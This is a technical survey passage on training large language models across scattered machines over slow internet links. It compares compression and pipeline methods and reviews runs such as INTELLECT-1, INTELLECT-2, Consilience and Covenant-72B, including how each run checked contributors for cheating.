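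SparseLoCo reduces the extra loss from using many replicas but does not remove it. With 32 replicas and 50 inner steps, its best loss was 2.88, compared with 2.93 for DiLoCo and 2.69 for conventional training. The differences were smaller for a 2-billion-parameter model with 16 replicas, where SparseLoCo reached 2.36, DiLoCo 2.37 and conventional training 2.34.

Many leading models, including DeepSeek-V3, use a "mixture of experts", a design in which each token passes through only part of the model. SparseLoCo trained a small model of this kind, with 645 million parameters, to a loss of 2.741, almost the same as the 2.739 reached by conventional training.

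### Training while the data travels

SparseLoCo's replicas still stop training at each exchange. Streaming DiLoCo lets replicas keep training by dividing the model into fragments and sending one at a time in the background.

In the experiments by Douillard and colleagues, each fragment consisted of three of the model's layers. The replicas exchange each fragment on its own schedule. For example, with two fragments and 100 inner steps between exchanges of the same fragment, they would exchange the first at steps 100 and 200, and the second at steps 150 and 250.

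When a fragment is due, each replica sends its pseudo-gradient for those layers and continues training. The average arrives one or more steps later. The replica applies the outer update to the version of the fragment from the previous exchange, which gives a new shared version. By then, its own version has moved on, so it mixes the two:

θ ← α × (own version) + (1 − α) × (shared version)

With α = 0.5, it averages the two versions. With α = 0, it discards the training it did on that fragment while waiting.

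Sending updates in fragments reduces peak bandwidth, the fastest rate at which the link must carry data, but not the total amount sent. Suppose the replicas of a 10-billion-parameter model exchange 4 bits per parameter every 100 inner steps, and each step takes 20 seconds. That is 40 billion bits every 2,000 seconds, an average of 20 Mbps. But if the whole message has to arrive within one step, the link must carry 2 Gbps. Sending eight equal fragments, each within one step, lowers this to 250 Mbps. Allowing five steps per fragment lowers it to 50 Mbps, but the updates are older when they arrive.

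Douillard and colleagues compared the full system with conventional training, using a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 250 billion tokens. They used two replicas, 100 inner steps and a delay of one step.

| | Conventional | Streaming DiLoCo |
|---|---|---|
| Data exchanged | 4,418 terabytes | 11 terabytes |
| Calculated time, unlimited bandwidth | 6.75 hours | 6.75 hours |
| Calculated time, 1 Gbps | 1,097 hours | 8.75 hours |
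| Loss | 2.45 | 2.45 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 53.9% | 54.2% |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 44.2% | 41.9% |

Total traffic fell by a factor of 400. Exchanging less often accounts for a factor of 100, which leaves a factor of 4 for the lower-precision numbers. Separately, splitting the exchange into fragments cut peak bandwidth to an eighth of what DiLoCo needs.

The largest model trained had 4 billion parameters. Results for larger models came from a simulation, in which a 100-billion-parameter model kept its chips busy 95% of the time with at most 5 Gbps between sites, compared with about 300 Gbps for conventional training. The simulation assumed that communication within each site was never a bottleneck. A larger model may need less bandwidth than a smaller one, because the computing in each step grows faster than the messages, leaving more time to send them.

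Streaming also saves memory on the chips. DiLoCo stores five numbers per parameter, while conventional training stores three, because DiLoCo also needs an old copy of the parameters and the outer momentum. With streaming, the chips need these extra numbers only for the fragment they are exchanging, and the rest can stay in the server's ordinary memory. For a 100-billion-parameter model, Douillard and colleagues estimate the extra chip memory at about 2%.

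### DeMo, MuLoCo and DiLoCoX

Unlike DiLoCo, *DeMo* (Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues, 2024) synchronizes after every training step and relies entirely on compression to send less data. Each replica keeps its own momentum, built up from its gradients. It divides this momentum into blocks and applies the discrete cosine transform, which rewrites each block as a mixture of wave patterns. The replica sends the strongest few patterns and subtracts them from its momentum, so the momentum also serves as the error-feedback remainder. Without the subtraction, the replicas would keep sending nearly the same patterns.

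In Peng and colleagues' test with a 1-billion-parameter model, DeMo sent 55 megabytes per step instead of 2,417 and scored slightly better than conventional training on three benchmarks. But they used a recommended learning rate for conventional training, because tuning it over the full run would have cost too much. Sarfi and colleagues tuned their conventional baseline and found DeMo clearly worse, with a loss of 2.83 compared with 2.69. DeMo's replicas also sent nearly nine times as much data over the whole run as those of SparseLoCo, which reached a loss of 2.70. DeMo's replicas exchange data at every step, so any network delay slows every step.

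MuLoCo is DiLoCo with Muon in place of AdamW for the inner steps, and compression is optional. Muon adjusts each update to have about the same strength in every direction. Thérien and colleagues found that this brings the averaged pseudo-gradient closer to the one a single replica would produce. Adding replicas therefore does less harm than in DiLoCo, even after accounting for Muon's advantage over AdamW in conventional training.

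The largest MuLoCo test trained a model with 15 billion parameters, larger than any in the DiLoCo comparisons, on 16 replicas that synchronized every 30 steps. It nearly matched MuLoCo with one replica and equalled conventional AdamW training on benchmarks. The settings were extrapolated from models of up to 3.1 billion parameters, not tuned at the larger size.

Qi and colleagues used DiLoCoX on a 107-billion-parameter model, the largest for any of these methods. They ran it on 160 chips in one cluster, split each replica among several machines, and used software to limit the links between replicas to 1 Gbps. The replicas exchanged pseudo-gradients about every 125 steps. Each pseudo-gradient was first compressed with a low-rank approximation, which replaces a large table of numbers with the product of two smaller ones, and the numbers in the smaller tables were then rounded to 4 bits each.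 The replicas trained for another full round while each average was being sent, so every outer update arrived a round late.

The system processed 3,728 tokens per second, 357 times as many as conventional training over the same links. At that speed, a trillion tokens would still take more than eight years. Qi and colleagues describe the drop in quality as negligible, but the loss rose from 3.90 to 4.20, raising perplexity by 35%. They trained for only 4,000 steps, on a small collection of Wikipedia articles. The experiment shows that a model of this size can learn over slow links, but it doesn't show that the method can produce a competitive model.

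The loss figures below compare each method with conventional training, except MuLoCo's, which compares 16 replicas with one.

| Method | What a replica sends | How often | Model size in test | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Streaming DiLoCo | Fragments, 4 bits per value | Each fragment every 100 steps | 1 billion | None |
| SparseLoCo | Largest 6.25% of values, 2 bits each | Every 50 steps | 2 billion | +0.9% |
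| DeMo | Strongest patterns in the momentum | Every step | 512 million | +5% |
| MuLoCo | Whole pseudo-gradient | Every 30 steps | 15 billion | Almost none |
| DiLoCoX | Low-rank approximation, 4 bits per value | About every 125 steps | 107 billion | +7.7% |

The rows differ in training data, number of replicas and tuning, so they do not rank the methods.

### Where the savings run out

Hiding the wait works only while the delay is short. Douillard and colleagues found that a delay of up to 10 steps raised the loss of a 500-million-parameter model by less than 0.2%, but advised a limit of 5. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) tested a 5-step delay on a 1.5-billion-parameter model without dividing it into fragments. Training collapsed after about 900 steps with one group of settings and after about 500 with another. Dividing the model into fragments seems to be necessary for stability as well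 as for lower peak bandwidth, probably because only a small part of the model then receives an old update at any one time.

A short delay also hides little of the wait on a slow link. In the same study, five steps of overlap barely increased the share of time the chips spent computing. *GeoMesh* (2026) calculates the best possible case, in which the replicas send data throughout every round. Even then, messages at 32 bits per value would have left the chips waiting 37 to 83 seconds per round. Slow connections therefore need compression to shorten the wait before overlap can hide the rest.

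In DiLoCoX, compression raised the loss more than delay did. The loss would have been 4.15 instead of 4.20 without the delay, and 4.02 without the compression. Error feedback can recover some of the changes that compression leaves out, but each replica's unsent changes are stored at its own site. If somebody cuts off that site, those changes are lost unless another site has a copy.

Researchers have tested few combinations of these methods, and mostly on small models. Sarfi and colleagues combined SparseLoCo with Streaming DiLoCo's fragments in a 1-billion-parameter model with eight replicas. Peak traffic fell to a third, and the loss stayed at 2.51. *Heterogeneous Low-Bandwidth Pre-Training of LLMs* (2026) combined SparseLoCo with replicas split among several machines on slow links. Quality fell modestly, and the models had at most 1 billion parameters. Thérien and colleagues tested MuLoCo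 with compression and fragments on a 416-million-parameter model. GeoMesh leaves combining its compression with overlap to future work.

Sarfi and colleagues considered a conventional training run on Covenant-72B's data too expensive to be practical, so nobody has measured how much 146-fold compression reduces quality in a model of that size.

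## What smaller machines can contribute

DiLoCo and its compressed variants work over ordinary connections, but only on machines that can store and train the whole model. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024) points out that this requirement excludes people without access to a cluster. A developer who wants to use smaller machines has to split the model among them or give them work that does not involve updating the model.

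### The memory a replica needs

Training with AdamW takes at least four numbers per parameter: the parameter, its gradient and the optimizer's two running averages. At 32 bits (4 bytes) per number, a model with 70 billion parameters needs 70 billion × 4 × 4 bytes, or 1,120 gigabytes (GB). DiLoCo's two extra numbers per parameter add 560 GB, though a server can keep those in its ordinary memory. Intermediate results also take up memory.

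A gaming card such as Nvidia's RTX 4090 has 24 GB, so it would take 47 of them just to hold the 1,120 GB that a 70-billion-parameter run needs. A server with eight H100 chips has only 640 GB, but its owner could make the run fit by moving the optimizer's records into ordinary memory or by storing every number at 16 bits, which takes 560 GB but can make training unstable. DiLoCo therefore lets people with large servers join such a run, but not people with gaming computers.

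A small machine can also keep most of the model in ordinary memory and copy each layer to the graphics card when it is needed. In *SWARM Parallelism*, Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues (2023) tried this with four layers as wide as the 96 in GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. A batch took 273 minutes, compared with 168 when they split the layers among machines, and the copying method needed up to 190 GB of ordinary memory per machine. With narrower layers, copying was faster than splitting, so it suits models that are not very large.

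A single layer is small enough to train on a gaming card. *Decentralized Training Looms* (Long 2024) puts one layer of Meta's Llama 3 70B at about 2 GB when stored at 16 bits, which means about a billion parameters. Training it at 32 bits would take about 16 GB.

### Passing work along a pipeline

Pipeline parallelism divides a model's layers into stages and gives each machine one stage. The first machine runs a passage of text through its layers and sends the results to the second, which does the same, and so on until the last machine computes the loss. Gradients then pass back from the last machine to the first. Each machine calculates how its own parameters should change and sends the previous machine gradients that indicate how that machine's results should change. The developer keeps all the machines busy by having many passages in the pipeline at once.

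The messages between stages contain a list of numbers for every token, whose length is the model's width. A replica in DiLoCo can put off an exchange for hundreds of steps, but the next machine in a pipeline has nothing to work on until the results arrive. In a model with a width of 5,120, a passage of 4,096 tokens produces 671 million bits at each boundary between stages, which takes 3.4 seconds to send at 200 Mbps (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026, *Agora*). The machines in the paper's run typically needed less than 0.3 seconds to compute a stage.

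Wider models have an advantage here, which Ryabinin and colleagues call the square-cube law. In most of a model's calculations, each layer multiplies the list of numbers for a token by tables whose height and width both grow with the model's width. Doubling the width therefore doubles the data to send but quadruples the computing, so the chips have twice as much work to do for every bit they receive. (The name comes from a simplified case in which the batch grows too, so that data grows with the square of the width and computing with the cube.)

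They tested the law by connecting servers at 500 Mbps and measuring the share of time the chips spent computing:

| Model width | No added delay | 100-millisecond round trip |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 18% | 3% |
| 4,096 | 32% | 15% |
| 12,288 (GPT-3) | 82% | 60% |

A round trip between continents typically takes 100 milliseconds, so a model as wide as GPT-3 could in principle train across an ocean on a good home connection. But the servers used Nvidia's V100, a chip from 2017. A modern chip finishes its layers several times faster and then sits idle while data crosses the same link, so width alone is not enough on current hardware.

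A simple pipeline also runs at the pace of its slowest machine and stops if any machine fails. In SWARM, a system built by Ryabinin and colleagues, several machines hold copies of each stage. Each passage takes its own route through them, and faster machines receive more passages. If a machine drops out, its passages go to another with the same stage, and machines move from stages that have plenty to stages that have too few. In a simulation based on 32 hours of real departures and arrivals, moving machines between stages kept the pipeline at 96% of the best possible speed, compared with 83% without it.

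Ryabinin and colleagues used SWARM to train a language model for about four weeks on 400 low-power T4 chips, rented on terms that let the cloud provider reclaim them at any time. The loss followed nearly the same curve as in conventional training on 128 much faster chips. However, the model had only about a billion parameters, because each group of 16 layers shared one set. It took as much computing as an ordinary 13-billion-parameter model but had far fewer parameters to synchronize. With this design, the T4s ran at 92% of the speed they would have reached on a perfect network, compared with 46% with ordinary layers.

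### Shrinking the intermediate results

The compression methods that work for pseudo-gradients do badly inside a pipeline. An error in a pseudo-gradient affects one update, and error feedback can correct it later, but an error in an intermediate result carries through the calculations of every later stage and can grow at each boundary. Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues (2025), in *Subspace Networks*, tried to make the messages 100 times smaller by sending only the largest values or a low-rank approximation. In both cases, the model failed to learn properly.

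Ramasinghe and colleagues, who work at the startup Pluralis, changed the model so that there is less to send. In a standard language model, each layer adds its output to a running total, which one stage passes to the next. In their model, every layer can add only mixtures of the same 40 fixed patterns, so the running total for a token is its starting value plus some mixture of those patterns. The receiver can look up most of the starting value, because that part depends only on the token and its position, and the rest is also a mixture of the patterns.

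Let x be the running total for one token, e the part the receiver can look up, and U the table of patterns. The sender transmits

z = (x − e)U

and the receiver recovers

x = zUᵀ + e.

If the model is 4,096 numbers wide, z has 40 numbers, about 100 times fewer. The same patterns compress the gradients on the way back. Every 500 steps or so, the system adjusts the patterns slightly to suit what the model is learning.

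The receiver gets x back exactly, so nothing builds up from stage to stage. But the restriction itself could make the model worse, because its layers can no longer write whatever they like into the running total. Ramasinghe and colleagues argue that it costs little because the relevant parts of ordinary models drift toward a small set of patterns anyway. They trained a model with 2 billion parameters on eight cards for 12 hours to check:

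| Links between cards | Tokens per second | Perplexity on WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| 80 Mbps, uncompressed | 36 | 601.8 |
| 80 Mbps, compressed | 592 | 23.0 |
| 100 Gbps, uncompressed | 603 | 23.1 |

In a longer test, a 640-million-parameter model trained on 12 billion tokens reached a perplexity of 12.5 with compression and 12.6 without. Another test spread an 8-billion-parameter model over 64 cards in North America, Europe and Asia, with links of 60 to 350 Mbps. With compression, the model trained as fast as it did on the same number of cards in one region with links of at least 16 Gbps. Without compression, training was 13 times slower.

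These results are good evidence that a pipeline can work over home connections, but a single pipeline is slow wherever its machines are. At 592 tokens per second, training the 2-billion-parameter model on 20 tokens per parameter would take more than two years. A useful run needs many machines at every stage, and the copies of each stage have to synchronize, just as replicas do.

### An 8-billion-parameter model on volunteers' cards

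Pluralis first used the method with the public in Node0, a run that trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model over a volunteer network. The copies of each stage exchanged compressed gradients at every step, and Avraham and colleagues, also at Pluralis, found that waiting for these exchanges had become the main bottleneck.

In the next run, Pluralis-8B, the machines stopped exchanging gradients. Each machine updated its own copy of a stage, and every 20 steps the machines averaged 5% of their copies' parameters in the background, so each parameter was averaged once in 400 steps. Parameters change slowly, so an average that arrives a few steps late is still useful. To preserve the training done in the meantime, each machine added the difference between the average and its own earlier values to its current values instead of overwriting them.

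The run lasted 40 days in May and June 2026 and trained a model with 8.6 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. It took about 3 × 10²² FLOP, half as much as INTELLECT-1. A volunteer needed a graphics card with at least 24 GB of memory, 80 GB of system memory, a 200 Mbps connection and a round-trip delay of no more than 80 milliseconds. 330 volunteer machines took part, and more than half had an RTX 4090 or 5090, which are gaming cards.

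The system processed about 170,000 tokens per second. Relative to the rated speed of its chips, that was 63% of what a cluster of H100s achieves on a similar model. The final loss was 2.41. Avraham and colleagues also trained the model on a dedicated cluster for 27,000 of the 60,000 steps, and the loss there was slightly lower. The comparison shows that unreliable machines and slow links did little harm, but not how much harm the compression did, because the cluster run used the same compression and partial averaging. The evidence on compression still comes from the smaller models of Ramasinghe and colleagues.

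Volunteers also did only part of the work. Pluralis ran the first and last stages on its own cloud machines, which supplied 30% of the computing capacity, and ran four more of its own machines in each of the five stages in between. Only Pluralis machines calculated the averages, and a central service decided who could join and assigned each volunteer a stage. No volunteer held more than one stage, so none could have continued the run alone.

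Above the 200 Mbps minimum, a faster connection did not make a volunteer's machine more productive. Machines with longer delays did less work, although they also tended to have slower cards. The number of machines was the tighter limit. Pluralis admitted at most about 60 volunteers at a time, and two-thirds of the 612 internet addresses that asked to join never got in. Even when the last stage was slowing the whole pipeline, Avraham and colleagues chose not to add machines to it, because more copies would have drifted further apart. Adding copies of a single stage therefore carries a penalty similar to that of adding replicas in DiLoCo.

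Their analysis suggests that larger models would need less bandwidth for the same amount of computing, as the square-cube law predicts. But a larger model also needs more stages if the cards stay the same size, and every extra stage adds a trip across the network. A model with 80 layers, like Llama 3 70B, would need 80 stages at one layer per gaming card, and 1,280 cards with 16 copies of each stage. Pluralis-8B used about 100 machines. Nobody has tried to coordinate a pipeline of 80 stages and 1,280 cards over the internet.

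### Splitting a model by expert or by block

Mixture-of-experts models offer another way to divide the memory. Each layer divides its tokens among alternative parts, called experts, and different machines can hold different experts. Epoch AI names two systems that do this, Learning@home (Ryabinin and Gusev, 2020) and SPES (Zhang and colleagues, 2025). If a machine leaves, the model loses some experts but can still process text with the others, unlike a pipeline that has lost a stage.

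The drawback is more network traffic. In a pipeline, a token's data moves once per stage, but here it may have to travel to several machines and back at every layer that has experts. Learning@home needs at least 1 Gbps of bandwidth, according to Ryabinin and colleagues. DeepSeek limited how many servers each token could be sent to when it trained DeepSeek-V3, even inside its own data center.

*Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (Toth and Oprisa, 2026) describes a way to train a model without sending intermediate results between machines. Layers in the middle of a model normally have no target of their own and learn only from the gradients that later layers send back. BlockTrain divides the model into blocks and gives each block its own task, which is to recover the correct answer from the preceding text and a version of the answer blurred with random noise. Some blocks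 train on heavily blurred answers and others on lightly blurred ones. In the finished model, the blocks run one after another to turn pure noise into text. Machines that train the same block average their updates, but different blocks share only a small table that represents the tokens.

A model with three blocks reached a loss of 1.36 on a collection of Wikipedia articles, compared with about 1.32 for ordinary training. The model had only about 40 million parameters by the usual estimate. Toth and Oprisa also report that a machine training one block needed 500 times less optimizer memory than training the full model would, but training one of three equal blocks should reduce that memory about threefold.

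The method also got worse as the blocks got smaller. In short runs with 12 layers in total, the loss was 2.20 with three blocks of four layers and 2.73 with twelve blocks of one layer. Small machines would need small blocks, so this is a serious weakness unless larger models behave differently. In a simulation of slow connections, the loss was 1.91 whether all updates or 86% of them arrived in time, but it rose to 2.29 when only 22% did. BlockTrain has worked over the real internet with three machines. The idea is interesting but at an early stage, and it is not yet a way to train large models.

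### Why reinforcement learning disperses more easily

All these methods are for pretraining, the main training phase. Developers then often use reinforcement learning to improve a model's reasoning. They give the model problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics or coding exercises, and have it write many attempts at each. The program scores the attempts, and the model is then updated to make the better attempts at each problem more likely.

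Generating attempts takes much less memory than updating the model, because a machine has to hold only the parameters. For a model with 32 billion parameters, that is 64 GB at 16 bits, compared with 512 GB for training at 32 bits. The machines do not need to communicate with one another, and they send back little data. An attempt of 10,000 tokens takes up about 40 kilobytes, whereas a pseudo-gradient for the same model would take up 16 GB even at 4 bits per value. If a machine drops out, the run loses only the attempts that machine was working on.

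Writing attempts is also a large part of the work. Kryś and colleagues say there can easily be 1,000 forward passes through the model for every backward pass. That ratio overstates the difference in computing, because a model writes one token per forward pass but can learn from a whole attempt in one backward pass. Epoch AI notes that the backward pass takes twice as much arithmetic as the forward passes. But writing takes more chip time, because the chips spend most of that time fetching parameters from memory.

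The heaviest traffic is the new parameters, which each machine must download after every update. Downloading 64 GB takes 17 minutes at 500 Mbps. In asynchronous reinforcement learning, the machines keep generating attempts with an old copy of the model while the new one downloads, so no machine has to wait. The old copy is often two to five updates behind, so its attempts differ somewhat from what the current model would have written, but a small difference seems to do little harm.

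### INTELLECT-2

Prime Intellect used this approach to train INTELLECT-2, a model of 32 billion parameters, starting from an existing reasoning model, QwQ-32B. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the first globally distributed reinforcement learning run for a model of that size. Contributors' computers around the world generated and scored attempts at mathematics and programming problems, and trusted machines in one place updated the model. Relay servers then passed the new parameters to the contributors, who could begin downloading before the whole file had reached the relays.

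According to Epoch AI, more than 800 machines took part, and generating attempts at problems used four times as much computing as updating the model. The run's design increased that ratio, because when all the attempts at a problem scored the same, which left nothing to learn from comparing them, the system discarded them and contributors had to generate more.

Anyone could join, so Jaghouar and colleagues had to assume that some contributors would cheat. A contributor could save effort by using a smaller model, stopping early or choosing easy problems. The main defense was TOPLOC. As a contributor's machine writes, it records a compact fingerprint of the model's internal results every 32 tokens, which slows it by about 1%. A trusted machine then runs the finished text through the correct model and compares the fingerprints. Checking is up to 100 times faster than writing because the trusted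 machine can process all the tokens at once. It can also check only a random sample, since contributors do not know which attempts it will pick.

Other checks covered ways around the fingerprints:

- A contributor could write with a small model and use the correct one only to make the fingerprints. The text would then contain too many tokens that the correct model considers unlikely, which the validators looked for.
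- To catch attempts that stopped early, they required each one to reach the maximum length or end at a point where the model gave stopping a probability above 10%.
- A formula based on the contributor's address and the current step chose the problems, so the validators could work out which ones each contributor should have received.

The checks also limit which machines can help. Kryś and colleagues point out that an Apple desktop computer with 512 GB of memory can run DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. But the model fits only if its parameters are rounded to about 6 bits or fewer, and TOPLOC is designed to detect contributors who round more coarsely than the developer specified. To use these machines, the developer would have to accept the rounded version for everyone.

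It is less clear that the run improved the model. Jaghouar and colleagues report that INTELLECT-2 did better than QwQ-32B, the model it started from. But Kryś and colleagues cite tests in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert et al., 2025) in which it seems to do worse. They add that the cause could be the dispersed training or problems that affect reinforcement learning in general. QwQ-32B had already been through reinforcement learning, so it may also have had little left to gain. INTELLECT-2 is therefore strong evidence that hundreds of strangers' machines can supply usable attempts, but it only weakly supports the claim that a model improves as much this way as it would in a cluster.

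Prime Intellect trained its next model, INTELLECT-3, in a single cluster, again using asynchronous reinforcement learning but on a larger scale. Epoch AI sees this as preparation for larger dispersed runs, since the technique would work in both settings. Prime Intellect may also have found a cluster more practical, even though it had working tools for dispersed training. In December 2025, INTELLECT-2 was still the largest decentralized reinforcement learning run. Prime Intellect has also used scattered machines to generate training data in its SYNTHETIC-2 project, with pipelines that split models too large for one machine across several.

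Generating training data, such as a model's attempts at problems, is the part of model development least tied to a large site. In INTELLECT-2 it accounted for four-fifths of the computing. The remaining fifth still needed machines with fast links, but not necessarily many of them. One or two eight-chip H100 servers have enough memory to update a 32-billion-parameter model, and about 17 have enough for one the size of DeepSeek-R1, though a fast run would need more. Such a cluster is far smaller than the sites that train leading models, and its owner could move the work elsewhere if the cluster lost power. The work still requires a capable model to start from. For INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect used one that the Chinese company Alibaba had already pretrained.

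## Training runs carried out over the internet

INTELLECT-2 therefore did not show whether scattered machines could also do the pretraining. Prime Intellect had tried this a few months earlier with INTELLECT-1. Nous Research followed with Consilience and Covenant AI with Covenant-72B, both larger models. In all three runs, each participant trained a full copy of the model on a server with about eight data-center chips.

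In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training run over the internet had used about a thousandth of the computing behind models such as Grok 4. These runs are still the best evidence of what training outside a data center requires, because each relied on substitutes for a data center's fast links, shared storage and staff. Some of the substitutes were services from a single company, which somebody could have cut off instead of a data center.

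### INTELLECT-1

Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 in 42 days, from October 10 to November 22, 2024. The model has 10 billion parameters and was trained on 1 trillion tokens, which took about 6 × 10²² FLOP. According to *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024), 30 contributors supplied servers with eight H100 chips each. They included individuals and companies, such as Hugging Face. The run began with 4 servers and grew to as many as 14, or 112 chips. The servers were in up to eight data centers in North America, Europe and Asia, so there were far fewer locations than contributors.

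The links between servers carried between 500 Mbps and 4 Gbps. The replicas used DiLoCo with 100 inner steps, which took 38 minutes, and sent their pseudo-gradients at 8 bits per value. Together, these measures cut traffic 400-fold compared with conventional training. The time lost to communication depended mostly on where the servers were:

| Location of servers | Median exchange | Time spent computing | Share of chips' theoretical speed |
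|---|---|---|---|
| No exchanges (baseline) | none | 100% | 43.3% |
| United States | 103 seconds | 95.7% | 41.4% |
| United States and Europe | 382 seconds | 85.6% | 37.1% |
| Three continents | 469 seconds | 83.0% | 36.0% |

The servers passed partial sums around a ring, so the slowest link limited the speed of the whole exchange. Fast links sometimes became slow for no apparent reason. A background program therefore kept measuring the connections and ordered the servers to make the slowest link in the ring as fast as possible.

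A server that joined partway through copied the model and optimizer state from one already taking part, which took 30 to 60 minutes, while the others waited. Jaghouar and colleagues had also tried letting the others continue training. This worked, but the new servers' loss jumped slightly in their first steps. Since new servers arrived only every few days, the team preferred to wait.

To detect departures, each server sent a signal to a small shared database every 2 seconds, and the system removed any server that was silent for 6 seconds. If a server failed during an exchange, the rest tried again without it. This worked for occasional departures, but when 4 of 12 servers disappeared at once, training suffered and the team went back to a saved copy of the model. With 14 servers in at most eight data centers, at least one data center must have held two or more, so a power cut there could have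 removed them together.

INTELLECT-1 scored 37.5% on MMLU. Meta's original LLaMA models, released in early 2023 and also trained on 1 trillion tokens, scored 35.1% with 7 billion parameters and 46.9% with 13 billion. On HellaSwag, INTELLECT-1 scored 72%, below both the smaller LLaMA (78%) and the larger one (81%). These are weak results for a model that used more computing than the smaller LLaMA and had access to newer training data. A more favorable comparison by Epoch AI puts INTELLECT-1 at about the same overall level as Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, which Alibaba trained around the same time with a similar amount of computing. The data and settings differed in both comparisons, so neither isolates the effect of training over the internet.

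Later training raised the MMLU score to 49.9%. Part of that training used the output probabilities of Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had trained on 16,384 H100s in a conventional cluster. Some of the finished chatbot's ability therefore came from a run that depended on a large site.

INTELLECT-1 could have continued without any single contributor, but it depended on some shared services. All the servers communicated through a private network from one company, Tailscale, and reported to the master store. Prime Intellect also approved the contributors. If Tailscale had closed the account, the exchanges would have stopped. But every server would still have had a full replica, and Prime Intellect could have connected them another way. Jaghouar and colleagues already wanted to switch because Tailscale slowed traffic between continents. An order to Prime Intellect itself would have been harder to get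 around.

### Consilience and the Psyche network

In 2025, Nous Research set out to train Consilience, a model with 40 billion parameters, on 20 trillion tokens. By the usual estimate, this would have taken 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 80 times as much as INTELLECT-1. The company chose the size partly because one eight-chip server can train a model that large.

The run used Psyche, a network that replaces the central server with a program on the Solana blockchain. A blockchain is a record that many independent computers store and update together, so shutting down one of them does not remove the program. Nous Research's *Democratizing AI* describes how a run proceeds:

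1. The program waits until enough participants have connected, and they download the current model.
2. It publishes a random number, from which each participant works out which text to train on.
3. The participants train and send their results directly to one another.
4. Some of them act as witnesses, who report to the program which results they received. Training continues only if enough witnesses report.
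5. After a fixed number of steps, such as 500, some participants save the model. Others can then leave or join.

If a participant stops responding, the others report it, the program removes it, and the remaining participants train on its share of the text.

Consilience's replicas exchanged results at every training step, using a version of DeMo, the method that sends only the strongest patterns in each replica's momentum. Nous Research reduced the messages to less than a third of their former size by sending only the sign of each pattern. It also let replicas begin the next step while results from the previous one were still arriving.

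Consilience did not get close to 20 trillion tokens. Lidin and colleagues, who developed Covenant-72B, tested a copy that had trained on 1.2 trillion, or 6% of the plan. That is about 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP, almost five times what INTELLECT-1 used, yet Consilience scored lower on all seven of their tests. Its MMLU score was 24.2%, about the same as guessing, compared with 32.7% for INTELLECT-1. (INTELLECT-1's higher score of 37.5% came from a version of the test that shows the model five solved examples first.)

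These scores do not show that Psyche's training method damaged the model. Nous Research chose broad training data, including 4 trillion tokens in languages other than English, over data selected to improve benchmark scores. It also postponed annealing, a final phase of training on higher-quality text that usually raises such scores, and the tested copy came from early in the planned run. But with these scores, Consilience cannot serve as evidence that a 40-billion-parameter model trains well over the internet.

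Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* announced a move "from provability to performance", in which the company would use the Psyche network for smaller experiments and for further training of a 36-billion-parameter model from ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. Nous Research has since released Hermes 4.3, its first production model whose later training ran entirely on Psyche, on machines "spread out through data centers".

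Psyche removed some of INTELLECT-1's dependencies. The blockchain program did the work of the master store, and about 90% of connections between participants were direct, and relay servers carried the rest. The participants stored copies of the model on Hugging Face, but newcomers could also get one from other participants, so losing Hugging Face would not have stopped the run.

Participants still needed approval because Nous Research had no practical way to catch cheating. Its idea was to give two machines the same work and compare the answers. But machines that do the work correctly still produce slightly different results, because chips round numbers differently and each replica has a slightly different model. The comparison would have to allow small differences to avoid rejecting honest work, and an attacker could use that allowance to influence the model a little at a time.

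Nous Research's description of runs on the Psyche network as having "no human intermediary" is fair for the routine steps, but people decided who could join and which model to train. The network was hard to switch off, yet its first large run ended far short of its target when the organizer changed plans.

### Covenant-72B

Covenant AI finished the largest of the three models, Covenant-72B, in March 2026. It has 72.7 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, which comes to about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, eight times as much as INTELLECT-1. Lidin and colleagues call it the largest run of its kind by both model size and computing. The computing claim may not hold, because Epoch AI estimates that the largest earlier runs, including Consilience, used up to 6 × 10²³ FLOP.

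Anyone with suitable hardware could take part without approval. Each participant, or peer, needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips. At least 70 peers contributed over the whole run, but each round was limited to 20 and averaged 16.9. Twenty peers with eight chips each would have 160 chips, slightly more than two of Nvidia's 72-chip racks hold.

In each round, the peers trained for 20 minutes and then exchanged pseudo-gradients, which SparseLoCo had compressed 146-fold. Lidin and colleagues report that the exchange took 70 seconds on average, so the peers spent 94.5% of their time computing. The run took 6,190 rounds of 21 minutes each, or about three months.

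That figure needs some caution, because 70 seconds is too short to send messages of this size at the stated limit of 500 Mbps. At that speed, each exchange would take ten minutes, and the peers would have spent only about two-thirds of their time computing. They may have had faster connections than the paper assumes, which is plausible for servers of this kind.

Even while computing, the peers used their chips less efficiently than INTELLECT-1's servers did. Each peer processed 192 passages of 2,048 tokens in each of 30 inner steps, or about 9,800 tokens per second. That is roughly a quarter of the theoretical speed of eight B200s, whereas INTELLECT-1's servers reached 36% to 41% of theirs. The network does not explain this difference, because the calculation covers only the 20 minutes of training.

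### How Gauntlet scored contributions

Open participation meant that Covenant AI had to deal with peers who were careless or dishonest. Participants earned cryptocurrency for useful work, which gave them a reason to pretend to have done it. The run used a scoring system called Gauntlet, in which a machine called the validator decides whose pseudo-gradients to include:

1. Each peer receives its own selection of text, trains on it and uploads a pseudo-gradient.
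2. The validator runs quick checks on every peer, such as whether it is responding and whether its model matches the shared one.
3. For a sample of peers, it measures the model's loss on a little text before and after applying the peer's pseudo-gradient. The larger the drop, the better the score.
4. It compares the drop on text the peer was supposed to use with the drop on other text. If the other text improved more, the peer gets a negative score.
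5. It adds the results to a running rating, similar to those for players of online games, so that one lucky round has little effect.
6. It selects the best-rated peers, up to 20, and everyone downloads and averages their pseudo-gradients.

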